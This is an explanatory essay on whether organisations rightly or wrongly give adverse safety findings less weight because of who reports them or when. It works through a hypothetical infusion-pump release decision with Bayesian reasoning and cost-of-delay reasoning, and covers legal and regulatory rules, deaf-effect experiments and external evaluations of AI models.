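# Whether organisations discount adverse technical assessments because of their source or timing

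## What it means to discount a technical finding

Organisations that build aircraft, medical devices, software or artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on people who check whether the product is safe. These include the organisation's own engineers and testers, as well as auditors, government inspectors and university researchers. An adverse technical assessment is a finding, by someone with technical knowledge, that a system is unsafe, defective or not ready. An organisation that receives one may repair the system, delay it, or go ahead anyway. If it goes ahead, its managers may have given the finding too little weight because of who produced it or when it arrived.

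The explanation that managers discounted a finding because of its source or timing contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence: that they gave the finding less weight than its content alone justified, that source or timing was the reason, and that the reason was a bad one. The third claim does not follow from the first two. Most people would want a manager to trust an accredited laboratory over an anonymous email, even though that means weighing findings by their source.

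### What can happen to a finding

In a hypothetical case, a company makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. Nine days before the company decides whether to release a new model, a contract tester restarts the new pump 200 times. Three times, the pump loses its record of the dose it has just given, so a nurse could give the dose twice.

A tester who finds a fault may tell nobody because her contract is up for renewal and she guesses that bad news will not help. Researchers call this reluctance the mum effect. If she does write the fault up, her supervisor may cut it from the summary that goes to the release committee. This is suppression, which means keeping a finding from being written, passed on or published. In both cases the committee receives nothing, so it cannot tell which happened. NASA, the US space agency, set up a formal procedure for disagreement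 partly to address this problem. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, there had been notable examples of dissenting views that never reached decision-makers at the right level.

A committee discounts a technical finding when it reads the report but gives it less weight than its content alone warrants, for example because the tester is a contractor or the release date is close. This overlaps with what researchers on software projects call the deaf effect, which Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, defines as managers' failure to hear, respond to or accept reports of trouble and change a failing course of action.

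The committee may also give the report full weight and still release the pump. Suppose the members ask a second engineer to repeat the restarts, accept that the fault is real, establish that the hospital's own drug chart would catch a repeated dose, and record the tester's objection and their reasons for going ahead. They have then overruled her fairly. NASA's procedure aims to provide this kind of hearing. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests, and important enough for a timely review by higher management. The dissenter can appeal level by level up to the head of the agency. An older NASA guide, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, required a sound rationale, sufficient importance, and a specific request that the agency record and resolve the dissent. "I would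 not do it that way, but I can live with it" did not qualify. A dissenter who meets the conditions gets a review but may still be overruled.

Discounting a finding means giving it less weight, which is separate from overruling it, and either can happen without the other. A committee that gives contractors' findings less weight may still stop the release if three failures in 200 look bad enough even after the discount. The decision to go ahead is often the only thing on the public record, and that alone does not show whether the organisation discounted the finding.

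Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, faced a related problem when studying safety work that preceded accidents. They were looking for "probative blindness", their term for a safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. To isolate it, they looked for activities that left decision-makers' beliefs unchanged. They first had to exclude checks that nobody carried out and checks that changed people's minds but led to no effective response.

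A finding can fail to change anyone's mind for reasons unconnected with source or timing. Rae and Alexander describe one such reason, motivated scepticism, which is the habit of examining unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones. Managers may reject the analysis outright, read it in a way its authors did not intend, or commission a second opinion and prefer it without any technical reason. Test teams do something similar when they blame the test and repeat it until the result is favourable. A pump committee that treated all bad news this way, whoever brought it and whenever it came, would be discounting findings because they were unwelcome, and would do the same if a famous professor replaced the contract tester.

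### Source and timing

"Source" covers at least five things about who produced a finding and how it was reported. The first is the reporter's role, especially whether reporting problems is part of the job, as it is for an auditor (a role-prescribed reporter) but not for a programmer who happens to find a fault. The others are the reporter's employer, standing (rank and reputation), stake (what they gain or lose by the outcome), and channel (the route by which the finding travels, such as a test report, a hotline or a newspaper).

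The pump tester's role should help her, but her standing probably does not. She works for an agency, she has a contract to lose, and her report goes through a supervisor who wants the release. If the committee dismisses her report, any of these could be the cause, and the remedies differ. For example, giving her a permanent post would change her employer but leave her just as junior.

Some organisations try to control parts of a finding's source, such as the objector's role and stake in the project. NASA's governance handbook (2023) describes "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, whom the agency appoints and funds separately from the projects they oversee. This gives them the role of objecting and removes some of their stake in a project's success. Dissent channels vary more. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of these channels in US government agencies by the watchdog group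 Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that some are meant only to make leaders aware of a disagreement, while others, mostly where disputes are technical, investigate it and reach a conclusion. Some channels accept contractors and some accept only employees, so the pump tester's finding might have an official route in one agency and none in another. POGO also found few public success stories in which a channel had led to change.

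Rae and Alexander summarise Kewell's theory about reputation. When an organisation has built up a strong public belief in its own safety, that belief withstands new information, especially when it comes from someone with little social power. The theory plausibly explains why an organisation might ignore a junior tester, but because it is drawn from accidents, it cannot show how often this happens.

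A finding's timing can be judged against the decision or against the version of the system being decided on. A finding comes too early when it concerns an unfinished version. The pump's programmers may reply that they have since rewritten the restart code, and they may be right. It comes too late when it arrives just before the decision, after the company has booked the factory and promised deliveries. It may also come after release, when the pumps are already in hospitals and the company has to decide whether to recall them rather than whether to release them.

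### The same-content test

An organisation discounts a technical finding because of its source or timing if it would have given the same content more weight had it come from another source or at another time.

In a study of peer review, *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a manuscript that a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher had written together, and varied the name on it. When only the laureate's name appeared, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 65% when only the little-known author's name appeared. The text was identical, so the names account for the 42-point gap. Prominence may not explain all of it, because the two men also differed in race and in the origin of their names.

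The most useful figure in the experiment may be the 48% of reviewers who recommended rejection when the manuscript carried no name. Discounting a finding means giving it less weight than its content alone would earn, and the anonymous version shows roughly what the content earned. The rejection rate was 17 points higher than this baseline when the manuscript carried the unknown author's name and 25 points lower when it carried the laureate's. Without the baseline, nobody could tell whether reviewers were marking one author down or the other up. Most real disputes have no such baseline, so when an organisation listens to its chief engineer and ignores a contractor, it could be undervaluing the contractor, overvaluing the chief engineer, or both.

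The experiment studied manuscript reviewers rather than managers with a release date. A more basic difference is that outside an experiment, the same finding hardly ever comes from two sources. The chief engineer would have had the design files, a better test rig and colleagues to check her work, so her report on the pump would have been better. If the committee would have listened to her, part of the reason may be the quality of her evidence, which is a matter of content rather than source.

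The effect of timing is even harder to isolate than the effect of source. A reviewer can read the same manuscript under a different name, but nobody can deliver the pump report six months earlier and hold everything else fixed, because the pump was different then. The repair would also have been easier. At that stage it might have taken a programmer a week, whereas nine days before release it means repeating the safety tests and breaking a delivery contract. A committee that believed the tester completely and gave the finding the same weight both times could sensibly make the repair in the first case and ship in the second. A late warning that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence of discounting.

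In practice, belief in a finding is hard to separate from the cost of acting on it. Rae and Alexander tentatively suggest that a lack of time to address problems is one condition in which safety work stops changing beliefs at all. They observe that project schedules often assume the safety work will find nothing. People who have no time to fix a problem have a reason to doubt the finding, and if they doubt it for that reason, its late date has affected how much weight they give it.

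To tell these apart, an investigator has to know what the decision-makers believed, which the record seldom shows. Rae and Alexander point out that actions alone cannot distinguish a reasonable person with a false belief from an unreasonable person with a true one. Testimony after an accident is little better, since witnesses reconcile what they thought then with what they know now. Rae and Alexander assume that people acted reasonably on their beliefs, then look for behaviour that fits only one belief. In place of a clean test, the best evidence is documents from before the outcome, such as minutes in which a manager objects to the tester rather than the test, or records of similar findings from different people that were held to different standards of proof.

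### Evaluations of AI models

The same difficulty is more acute with AI developers. Safety tests of an AI model are called internal evaluations when the developer's own staff run them and external evaluations when an outside body does. Before release, both generally use a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training, so a finding may concern a version that the public never uses. At release, the developer describes the model's tests and safeguards in a system card, so it often writes the main public account of findings against its own product.

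Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that most external evaluators have tested checkpoints through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and receiving its answers, without access to the developer's live internal systems. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that their technical information and time have also been limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that pre-release access has rarely come more than a few weeks before launch. An external finding is therefore likely to arrive late and to rest on thinner evidence than an internal one. If the developer goes ahead despite the finding, the reason could be its external source, its thinner evidence or its timing.

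Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators would get access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, preferably on a continuous basis. Outsiders could then base their findings on the evidence available to insiders and deliver them in good time, so a developer that still gave those findings less weight would have fewer innocent explanations. The developer could remove sensitive information from the published report, but the evaluators would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

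### Hindsight selection and outcome bias

Much of what the public knows about ignored warnings comes from disaster inquiries, which are skewed by hindsight selection. Suppose that over ten years the pump company sets aside 100 adverse findings, and that five of them prove correct and patients are harmed. Investigators examine only those five. In every file they find an engineer who gave a warning and managers who did not act, so a reader of the five reports could easily conclude that engineers' warnings are nearly always right. Nobody investigates the other 95, or the warnings the company heeded, whether those prevented an accident or merely wasted a month. These figures are made up, and the real ones are unknown for most industries.

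Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that intelligence failures such as Pearl Harbor never escape national attention, while successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside the government. A successful warning can even look like an error. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, cites the argument that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost the element of surprise, the prediction turns out false and the analysts lose credit for the warning.

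Betts holds that authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, but one of his footnotes illustrates the opposite hazard. It repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied all his colleagues' predictions of war, and claimed to have been "only wrong twice". He was right in almost every year, but his two errors were presumably the world wars. Judging whether he was right to dismiss the warnings, or how much weight any report deserves, requires considering both the number of false alarms and the size of the possible disaster.

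Even with a fair sample of cases, knowing the outcome distorts judgement of the people who made the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to read descriptions of medical decisions and rate the quality of the thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician made the same decision with the same information. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure.

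The original study had only twenty students, each of whom saw both versions of a case, and many said they had simply repeated their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery part with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was large, between about 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among participants who said the outcome should not count.

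Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know the result overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey's students were told the odds, and they still rated the physician's decision lower when the outcome was bad. In an inquiry the two biases can act together, with hindsight bias making the warning seem more convincing than it was and outcome bias making the managers who rejected it seem more careless than they were.

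Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome is fair evidence when a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result then makes it somewhat more likely that warning signs were visible. The outcome matters less as the record becomes more complete. Once an investigator has the pump tester's report, the committee's minutes and the results of the repeated restarts, neither a later injury nor a long run without injuries adds anything to the case for or against the committee. If the members dismissed the report because a contractor wrote it, they discounted it, even if no nurse ever gives a second dose.

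## When source or timing is a good reason to give a finding less weight

A committee may be right to discount a contractor's report. If most of the contractor's past reports were false alarms, that record is relevant to how much weight the new one deserves. Whether the discount is justified depends largely on its size, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how large it should be.

### Error rates and the weight of a report

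Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In terms of odds, it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the system is unsafe before anyone reports on it, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. To find it, the committee needs to know what share of unsafe systems the reporter flags and what share of safe systems she flags.

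Suppose that 10% of new pump models are unsafe, which makes the prior odds 1 to 9. The report could come from a careful evaluator, a habitual alarmist, or an insider who loses something by reporting, such as a promotion. The rates in the table are invented.

| Reporter | Flags unsafe systems | Flags safe systems | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance of unsafe system after a flag | Chance of unsafe system after no flag |
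|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful evaluator | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 2% |
| Habitual alarmist | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Insider who pays a price | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% | 6% |

Of 1,000 pump models, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. The careful evaluator flags 80 of the unsafe models and 90 of the safe ones, so 47% of her 170 alarms are correct. The alarmist flags 90 unsafe models, more than anyone else, but she also flags 540 safe ones, so only 14% of her alarms are correct. The insider speaks up only when she is nearly certain. She flags 40 unsafe models and 18 safe ones, so 69% of her alarms are correct.

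All three could hand in the same report, word for word, and the committee would be right to respond differently to each.

Their silence also differs in how much it should reassure the committee. The alarmist rarely stays quiet, so when she does, the committee can be almost as reassured as it would be by the careful evaluator's silence. The insider's silence is much less reassuring, because she fails to report 60 of the 100 unsafe models. A company that discourages reporting may therefore get highly credible alarms and still miss most of its faults.

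### What lateness changes

The committee also has to compare the loss from releasing an unsafe pump with the loss from delaying the release. A simple rule is to delay if the probability that the pump is unsafe, multiplied by the first loss, exceeds the second. The rule assumes that the delay is long enough to find and repair any fault.

Suppose the loss would be 100 units, and a delay would lose 5 units early in development but 20 units nine days before release. The committee should then hold the release if the probability of the 100-unit loss is above 5% early on, or above 20% nine days before release.

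After the alarmist's report, there is a 14% chance that the pump is unsafe, so the expected loss from going ahead is 14 units. The loss from waiting is 5 units if the report arrives early and 20 if it arrives late, so the committee should wait after an early report and go ahead after a late one. The timing changes the loss from waiting but doesn't affect the probability that the pump is unsafe. After the careful evaluator's report, the expected loss from going ahead is 47 units, so the committee should wait on either date.

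A committee that wants to avoid a 20-unit delay may be tempted to lower the probability as well, say from 47% to 15%, and then release the pump. This counts the delay twice, once as a harm and once as a reason to doubt the finding.

A finding's lateness is sometimes evidence about its reliability. Testers with three days to finish may make more errors, and an opponent of the project may save an objection until it will do the most damage. But these are claims about error rates, so the committee should include them in the likelihood ratio and needs evidence for them.

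The company is also partly responsible for the cost of delay, because it booked the factory before the testers had finished and so raised that cost from 5 units to 20. In this example it should have paid for an early check even if nobody had complained, because the prior risk of 10% was already above the 5% threshold. Going ahead after the alarmist's late report may be the best choice left, but the company's own schedule created that situation.

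### Findings about an older version

When a finding concerns an older version of the system, its age does change the probability that the current version has the defect. Suppose the careful evaluator tested the pump before the programmers rewrote the restart code, and there is a 30% chance that the defect survived the rewrite. The chance that the current pump has it is 47% × 30%, or about 14%, not counting any new defects the programmers introduced. Her old finding now deserves about as much weight as a new alarm from the alarmist, and the committee should still hold the release at the early price but not at the late one. AI developers face the same question when an evaluator has tested an early version of a model, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

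The 30% is the weak point in this calculation because it often comes from the programmers who did the rewrite, and they have a stake in believing it worked. The committee can avoid relying on them by repeating the test on the current version.

The retest is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Nine days before release, the committee would release the pump without a retest, with an expected loss of 14.1 units. A perfectly accurate retest has a 14.1% chance of finding the defect, in which case the committee delays the release and loses 20 units. Otherwise it releases a pump free of the defect. The expected loss with the retest is therefore 2.8 units, a saving of 11.3. If the retest has the careful evaluator's error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it still saves about 7.3 units on average.

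Early in development, a perfect retest would be worth only 4.3 units, because the committee could delay the release and lose only 5 units. Retests are most valuable near the deadline, when delaying the release and going ahead without a retest both carry large expected losses. They also have to be quick. A retest of two hundred restarts might take a day, but one that held up the release and lost 20 units would not be worth running.

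The mathematician I. J. Good gave a general version of this argument in 1967. He showed that gathering evidence maximises expected value if it takes negligible resources, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains. A committee that refuses a retest needing almost no resources because the original finding was out of date is making a mistake, even if the finding was indeed out of date.

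### Testimony and results that others can check

The philosopher Douglas Walton held that an attack on the speaker can be reasonable when the speaker's honesty or interests are relevant to the question, as when a lawyer cross-examines a witness. Logic textbooks have traditionally treated such an attack as a fallacy, the argument ad hominem ("against the person").

*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* compares Walton's approach with pragma-dialectics and the Bayesian approach. Pragma-dialectics treats argument as a discussion with procedural rules. An argument that breaks one is a fallacy and should not change anyone's belief. In the Bayesian approach, the reliability of a source affects how far its claims should change a listener's beliefs. An experiment that measured degrees of belief produced results that pragma-dialectics could not explain. These results are evidence about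 how people reason, but they don't establish whether that reasoning is sound.

Bayesian theory suggests that organisations may be reasoning well when they discount a finding because of its source. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argued in *The rationality of informal argumentation* that traditional fallacies can be strong or weak arguments depending on their content. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) applied this approach to source reliability in *Argument content and argument source* and predicted that content and source should interact. The likelihood ratio shows why. If a tester flags safe and unsafe pumps equally often, her ratio is 1, and even her most frightening report should not change the committee's opinion.

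All of this concerns testimony, which the listener accepts on the speaker's word. But listeners can check many technical findings for themselves. Suppose the tester says that the battery voltage drops below the memory chip's minimum during a restart. Any electrical engineer can check this with a data sheet and a meter, and once she has, it hardly matters who employed the tester.

Suppose the committee's own engineer repeats the restarts, using a test that catches 99% of unsafe pumps and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Before this check, the chance that the pump was unsafe was 14% if the alarmist had reported the fault and 69% if the insider had, a gap of 55 points. If the check confirms the fault and its errors are independent of the reporter's, the chances rise to 94% and over 99%, and the gap shrinks to about five points.

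Even when a committee can check a finding, it has two good reasons to consider the source. First, checks take time and skill, so a committee with 30 reports and two engineers may reasonably start with the reports from its most reliable testers. Second, the person reporting a finding may have chosen which result to pass on. If an alarmist ran 50 different tests and reported only the one failure, repeating that test would confirm the failure without revealing the other 49 results, so the committee should ask for all the results.

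### Advice from an interested party

The examples so far have treated error rates as fixed. But a reporter who wants something from the committee can choose her words with its reaction in mind, and the committee will know this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem. A well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message affects the sender only through the receiver's action, and the receiver can't check whether it is true. The paper shows that the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

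In a standard simple case of the model, the seriousness of the pump's fault runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The committee wants its repair spending to match the seriousness, while the tester always wants it to spend 0.1 more. If the committee took her figures at face value, she would add 0.1 to each one. The committee would learn to subtract 0.1, she would add more, and her exact figures would become useless.

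She can still tell the committee truthfully whether the fault is below or above 0.3. The committee then spends the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 if she reports "below" and 0.65 if she reports "above". If the fault is exactly 0.3, she wants the committee to spend 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so either report suits her equally. She prefers the smaller amount for any milder fault and the larger amount for any worse one, so she has no reason to lie.

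The tester could convey up to five grades of seriousness if she wanted only 0.02 more than the committee, but nothing if she wanted at least 0.25 more. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that under certain assumptions the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but they supplied a corrected proof, so the theorem stands.

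The committee should therefore rely on the broad range an interested party reports and disregard the exact figure. In this example, it should ignore whether the tester calls the fault 0.7 or 0.8 but act on her claim that it is above 0.3. The same reasoning applies to a manager whose bonus depends on the release. If he wants the committee to spend 0.1 less than it should, he can credibly report only whether the fault is above or below 0.7. If he says it is below, it could be anything from harmless to fairly serious.

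The model assumes that the receiver cannot check the message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, the committee has to consider what the manager has left out. If the manager shows it records of only 150 out of 200 restarts, the committee has good reason to suspect that some of the other 50 went badly.

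### Deciding in advance to ignore evidence

Managers can also dismiss a finding before they have seen it, because they are already sure the system is safe. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, presented a puzzle in a 1972 lecture that makes this look reasonable, and his colleague Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. For the pump, the argument runs as follows:

1. The committee knows that the pump is safe.
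2. If the pump is safe, any evidence that it is unsafe is misleading.
3. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
4. The committee should therefore disregard all future evidence that the pump is unsafe.

Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The committee may know today that the pump is safe, and so know that any evidence to the contrary would be misleading. After it sees three failed restarts, it may no longer know that the pump is safe. If so, it also no longer knows that the failures are misleading, and it has lost its reason to disregard them.

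The odds rule leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the committee is 99% sure that the pump is safe. An alarm from the careful evaluator should raise the probability of danger from 1% to about 7%, which is enough to justify an early delay, at a loss of 5 units. Only a committee that put the probability of danger at exactly zero could ignore every possible report, since zero multiplied by any ratio is zero.

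Most philosophers in the field accepted Harman's reply, but Sharon and Spectre argue in *Dogmatism Repuzzled* that it deals with only part of the puzzle. Kripke himself pointed out that the reply does not cover people who avoid the evidence altogether. A committee that cancels the restart test will never see the failures that would have changed its mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob Beddor has used Good's result to argue that it is irrational even to intend to avoid contrary evidence. The encyclopedia attributes to Rachel Fraser's work the counterargument that evidence often has a significant cost and that reaching a judgement partly means resolving to stop inquiring. If so, a committee is entitled to stop testing because of the cost of further tests, not because of its confidence alone.

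Weak evidence, such as perhaps a vague complaint from one nurse, is harder for Harman's reply to handle because it is not strong enough to destroy what the committee knows. Such reports can add up even when each one seems harmless to dismiss, and a committee that threw out each one as it arrived would not notice. Five independent reports with the alarmist's likelihood ratio of 1.5 have a combined ratio of 7.6, almost the same as one report from the careful evaluator.

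When the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with tiny droplets, he left out some whose values lay far from the range he thought plausible. In 1978 the historian Gerald Holton found from Millikan's notebooks how much contrary data he had not reported. Fraser considers this kind of data cleaning circular. Its defenders reply that a strong body of evidence can justify treating a few stray readings as errors. A wildly implausible reading is some reason to suspect the instrument, but a researcher who identifies bad readings only by their disagreement with the expected answer cannot then count the remaining agreement as confirmation.

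Discounting evidence in advance is sometimes legitimate. The encyclopedia gives the example of an auditor who expects to be handed a biased list of facts and ignores it when it comes, because of what he knows about how it was made. The committee may likewise discount a tester's readings if it learns that the voltmeter is broken, because it could know this without assuming that the pump is safe.

### Discounts that institutions write into rules

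Some courts and regulators have rules that give a finding less weight because of its source or timing. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), published in the Environmental Law Reporter, a US federal appeals court considered whether scientists could testify that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, causes limb defects. Two children with such defects had sued the manufacturer. The US Supreme Court had already told judges to admit scientific testimony only if it rests on reliable methods, and had listed a method's known or potential error rate as one factor to consider.

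The appeals court also considered whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit or had formed their opinions in order to testify. An expert who published her findings before any lawyer hired her had less reason to slant them, and her earlier reports limit how far she can change her story. Independent research must also usually satisfy the people who fund it. Few scientists are normally studying any one question, so a litigant has few to choose from when looking for a convenient answer.

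None of the plaintiffs' experts had studied whether Bendectin causes limb defects before they were hired to testify. The court did not exclude their testimony for that reason alone, and would have accepted other objective proof that their methods were sound, such as publication in a peer-reviewed journal. It also made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, whose practitioners work mainly for the courts. It excluded one expert's testimony because he gave no scientific basis for his conclusion. It would have been inclined to let the plaintiffs offer more proof of the other experts' methods, but excluded their testimony because none of them claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk, which California law required the plaintiffs to show.

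The discount therefore worked as a demand for further proof. A safety committee could sensibly make the same demand, but it should also test the company's evidence. The court did not have to test the manufacturer's own expert in the same way, because the plaintiffs carried the burden of proof. If a committee copied this arrangement, it would require the tester to prove the pump unsafe while accepting the company's assurances unexamined.

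The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets deadlines for members of the public to file contentions, which are specific objections to an application for a reactor licence. Under an older test, officials weighed eight factors before accepting a late contention, and the most important was whether the objector had good cause for missing the deadline. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2012) relied on this test when it filed a new contention about the Grand Gulf reactor after a court ruling on spent nuclear fuel that it could not have cited earlier.

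The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a March 2026 proposal, defined good cause for a late contention as filing promptly on the basis of new and materially different information. Very late contentions would also have to meet the standards for reopening a closed record, so that only critical issues could be admitted. The final rule has a similar cut-off. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC published it on 3 November 2026 for proceedings announced from 3 December, and contentions that raise new issues after a "Standard Hearing Completion Date" must meet the reopening standards.

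The NRC justified its proposal by the need to avoid delay and did not claim that late objections are more often wrong. This fits the cost-of-delay calculation, in which costlier delay calls for a higher threshold. But much of the cost comes from the government's own deadlines, including an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. The new schedule may also make some objections late through no fault of the objector. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that the agency's general counsel expects hearings to finish no later than the staff's technical review. An objector who learns something from the end of that review could therefore face the higher standard. The agency says its own duty to evaluate safety is unchanged, so excluding a contention does not end technical scrutiny of the reactor.

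The reopening standards also require anyone who relies on a confidential informant to identify the informant to the presiding officer and request a protective order, according to a 2025 text of the rule on CustomsMobile. The officer can then judge the informant's reliability without making the name public.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can extend its review of a drug when important information arrives late. Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a company that submits a major amendment in the last three months of the initial review agrees to a three-month extension, though the FDA may instead defer the amendment to the next review cycle. Smaller amendments do not extend the review, and the agency may either review or defer them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) notes that some commenters objected to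 this discretion to defer.

The FDA does use the extension rule. Citeline's *Aducanumab Approval Decision Delayed* reported that in January 2021 Biogen and Eisai announced a three-month delay, to 7 June, in the FDA's decision on their Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Pink Sheet's *A 3-Month Delay For A Better Label* found that new clinical trial data or analyses prompted many such extensions. An FDA procedure also requires the agency to send the applicant a letter that gives the new date and explains why the amendment counts as major.

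These amendments come from companies seeking approval, so the rule is not mainly a way for outsiders to report bad news. It also doesn't show whether deadlines lead to unsafe approvals, which researchers have studied by examining the safety records of drugs approved near a deadline. The rule is relevant here because it lets the agency take more time to read important evidence that arrives late. Deferral is also less dangerous at the FDA than it would be for the pump committee. A further review cycle normally follows only if the agency has declined to approve the drug, so patients are not taking it in the meantime. If the pump committee defers a report until after release, nurses will already be using the pump.

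### Conditions for a justified discount

To justify giving a finding less weight, an organisation should know something about the error rate of its source or of findings made at that stage. The claim that contractors exaggerate is not enough unless someone has compared contractors' past reports with what later testing found. The organisation should also have estimated the error rate before the finding was made, because it is easy to decide that a tester is unreliable just after she has reported bad news.

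An organisation that discounts an adverse finding because of its source or timing should apply the same standard to favourable findings from the same source or date. If three days of testing are too few to establish that a pump is faulty, they are also too few to establish that it is safe. The same standard can still give adverse and favourable findings different weight. If a reviewer often raises false alarms but rarely misses a real fault, her warnings deserve little weight and her all-clears deserve a good deal. The organisation should use the same estimates of her error rates in both cases.

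The organisation should check a finding before discounting it if the check costs less than the loss it would prevent on average. The committee can use the retest calculation to make this comparison. Discounting a finding is most defensible when nobody can check it in time.

Finally, the organisation should record its reason before it knows how the decision turned out. The record should state separately how likely the organisation thinks the fault is and what acting on it would cost. A later reviewer can examine a reason such as "We think there is a 14% chance that the fault is real, and a delay would cost more than the risk". "The report came too late" is harder to assess because it could mean that the committee disbelieved the tester, that it could not afford to act, or that nobody read the report.

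One objection is that organisations estimate the error rates themselves, so a company that wants to release its pump can call any inconvenient tester an alarmist and choose figures to match. Good data may not exist either, because a company that repairs every flagged pump without investigating further never learns which alarms were false. The judges in *Daubert* raised similar doubts in a footnote, asking what standard a court should use to decide whether an error rate is acceptable, and what it should infer when only a party's own experts have tested a method.

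The objection is a good reason to distrust the company's estimates, which themselves come from an interested party, but giving all reports equal weight would assume equal error rates without evidence. It is better to work out how bad the tester's record would have to be to justify the company's decision, and then check the record.

With a prior risk of 10% and the early delay cost of 5 units, no plausible discount would justify going ahead after an alarm, because the likelihood ratio would have to be below 0.47, meaning that the tester's alarms made a fault less likely. At the late cost of 20 units, the ratio would have to be below 2.25. A tester who catches 80% of unsafe pumps would then have to flag more than 35.6% of safe ones, or just over seven in every 20. An outside reviewer can compare that figure with her past reports. If she raised only two false alarms on the last 20 safe pumps,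 the company's case for discounting her is weak. If the company has no record of her work, it should repeat the test or ask someone without a stake in the release to estimate her error rate.

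## Experiments that change who reports the finding

An outside reviewer with a tester's record can work out how far a committee should discount the tester's reports. Researchers have studied how far people actually discount reports in experiments with policy papers, drug trials and warnings about failing projects. As in the peer-review experiment, they kept the text the same and changed the author. The results depend a good deal on what the experimenters said about the author.

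### Warnings about software projects

Research on the deaf effect began when Keil and Robey, two information systems researchers, interviewed auditors of software projects. They published their findings in 2001. According to *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016), these auditors remembered reporting bad news that managers ignored. One auditor thought managers had not believed the problem was serious, largely because the head of information systems and the project manager were telling them something different. Another wrote repeated reports until the company thanked the auditor over lunch and ended the auditor's work there.

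The interviews give only the auditors' side. In the first case the managers had informants who disagreed, and an auditor's memory can't establish who had the better evidence or whether the managers would have believed the same warning from the project manager.

Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) ran a role-playing experiment, reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*. Students played a decision-maker who hears from an auditor that a project is in trouble, and the experimenters varied the auditor's credibility. According to Sarens and Nuijten, credibility covered both expertise and reliability, and the experimenters described an unreliable auditor as someone who tends to "cry wolf". Students found the warning more relevant when it came from a credible auditor, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course.

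An auditor who often raises false alarms is much like the alarmist in the pump example, so the students' response was roughly consistent with Bayes' theorem. The experiment is good evidence that a reputation for false alarms affects how people receive a warning, but it gives little reason to think they judge warnings badly.

In a second experiment, Cuellar asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who has just received a report of serious problems, while management presses for the system to go into use. Each student decided whether to launch the system or hold it for further testing. Cuellar varied the reporter's credibility and added a new factor, whether reporting on the project was part of the reporter's job. He also measured how risky the students thought the situation was and how willing they were to take risks.

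He analysed the answers with partial least squares, a statistical method that estimates several linked relationships together. Credibility and role both affected how relevant the warning seemed, which in turn affected the decision. Students' perception of risk mattered at both steps, and their appetite for risk at the second.

The first link in this chain is better supported than the second, because Cuellar set the reporter's credibility and role, whereas the students rated the warning's relevance themselves. A student who had already decided to launch could have rated the warning irrelevant to justify that choice, which would produce much the same statistics.

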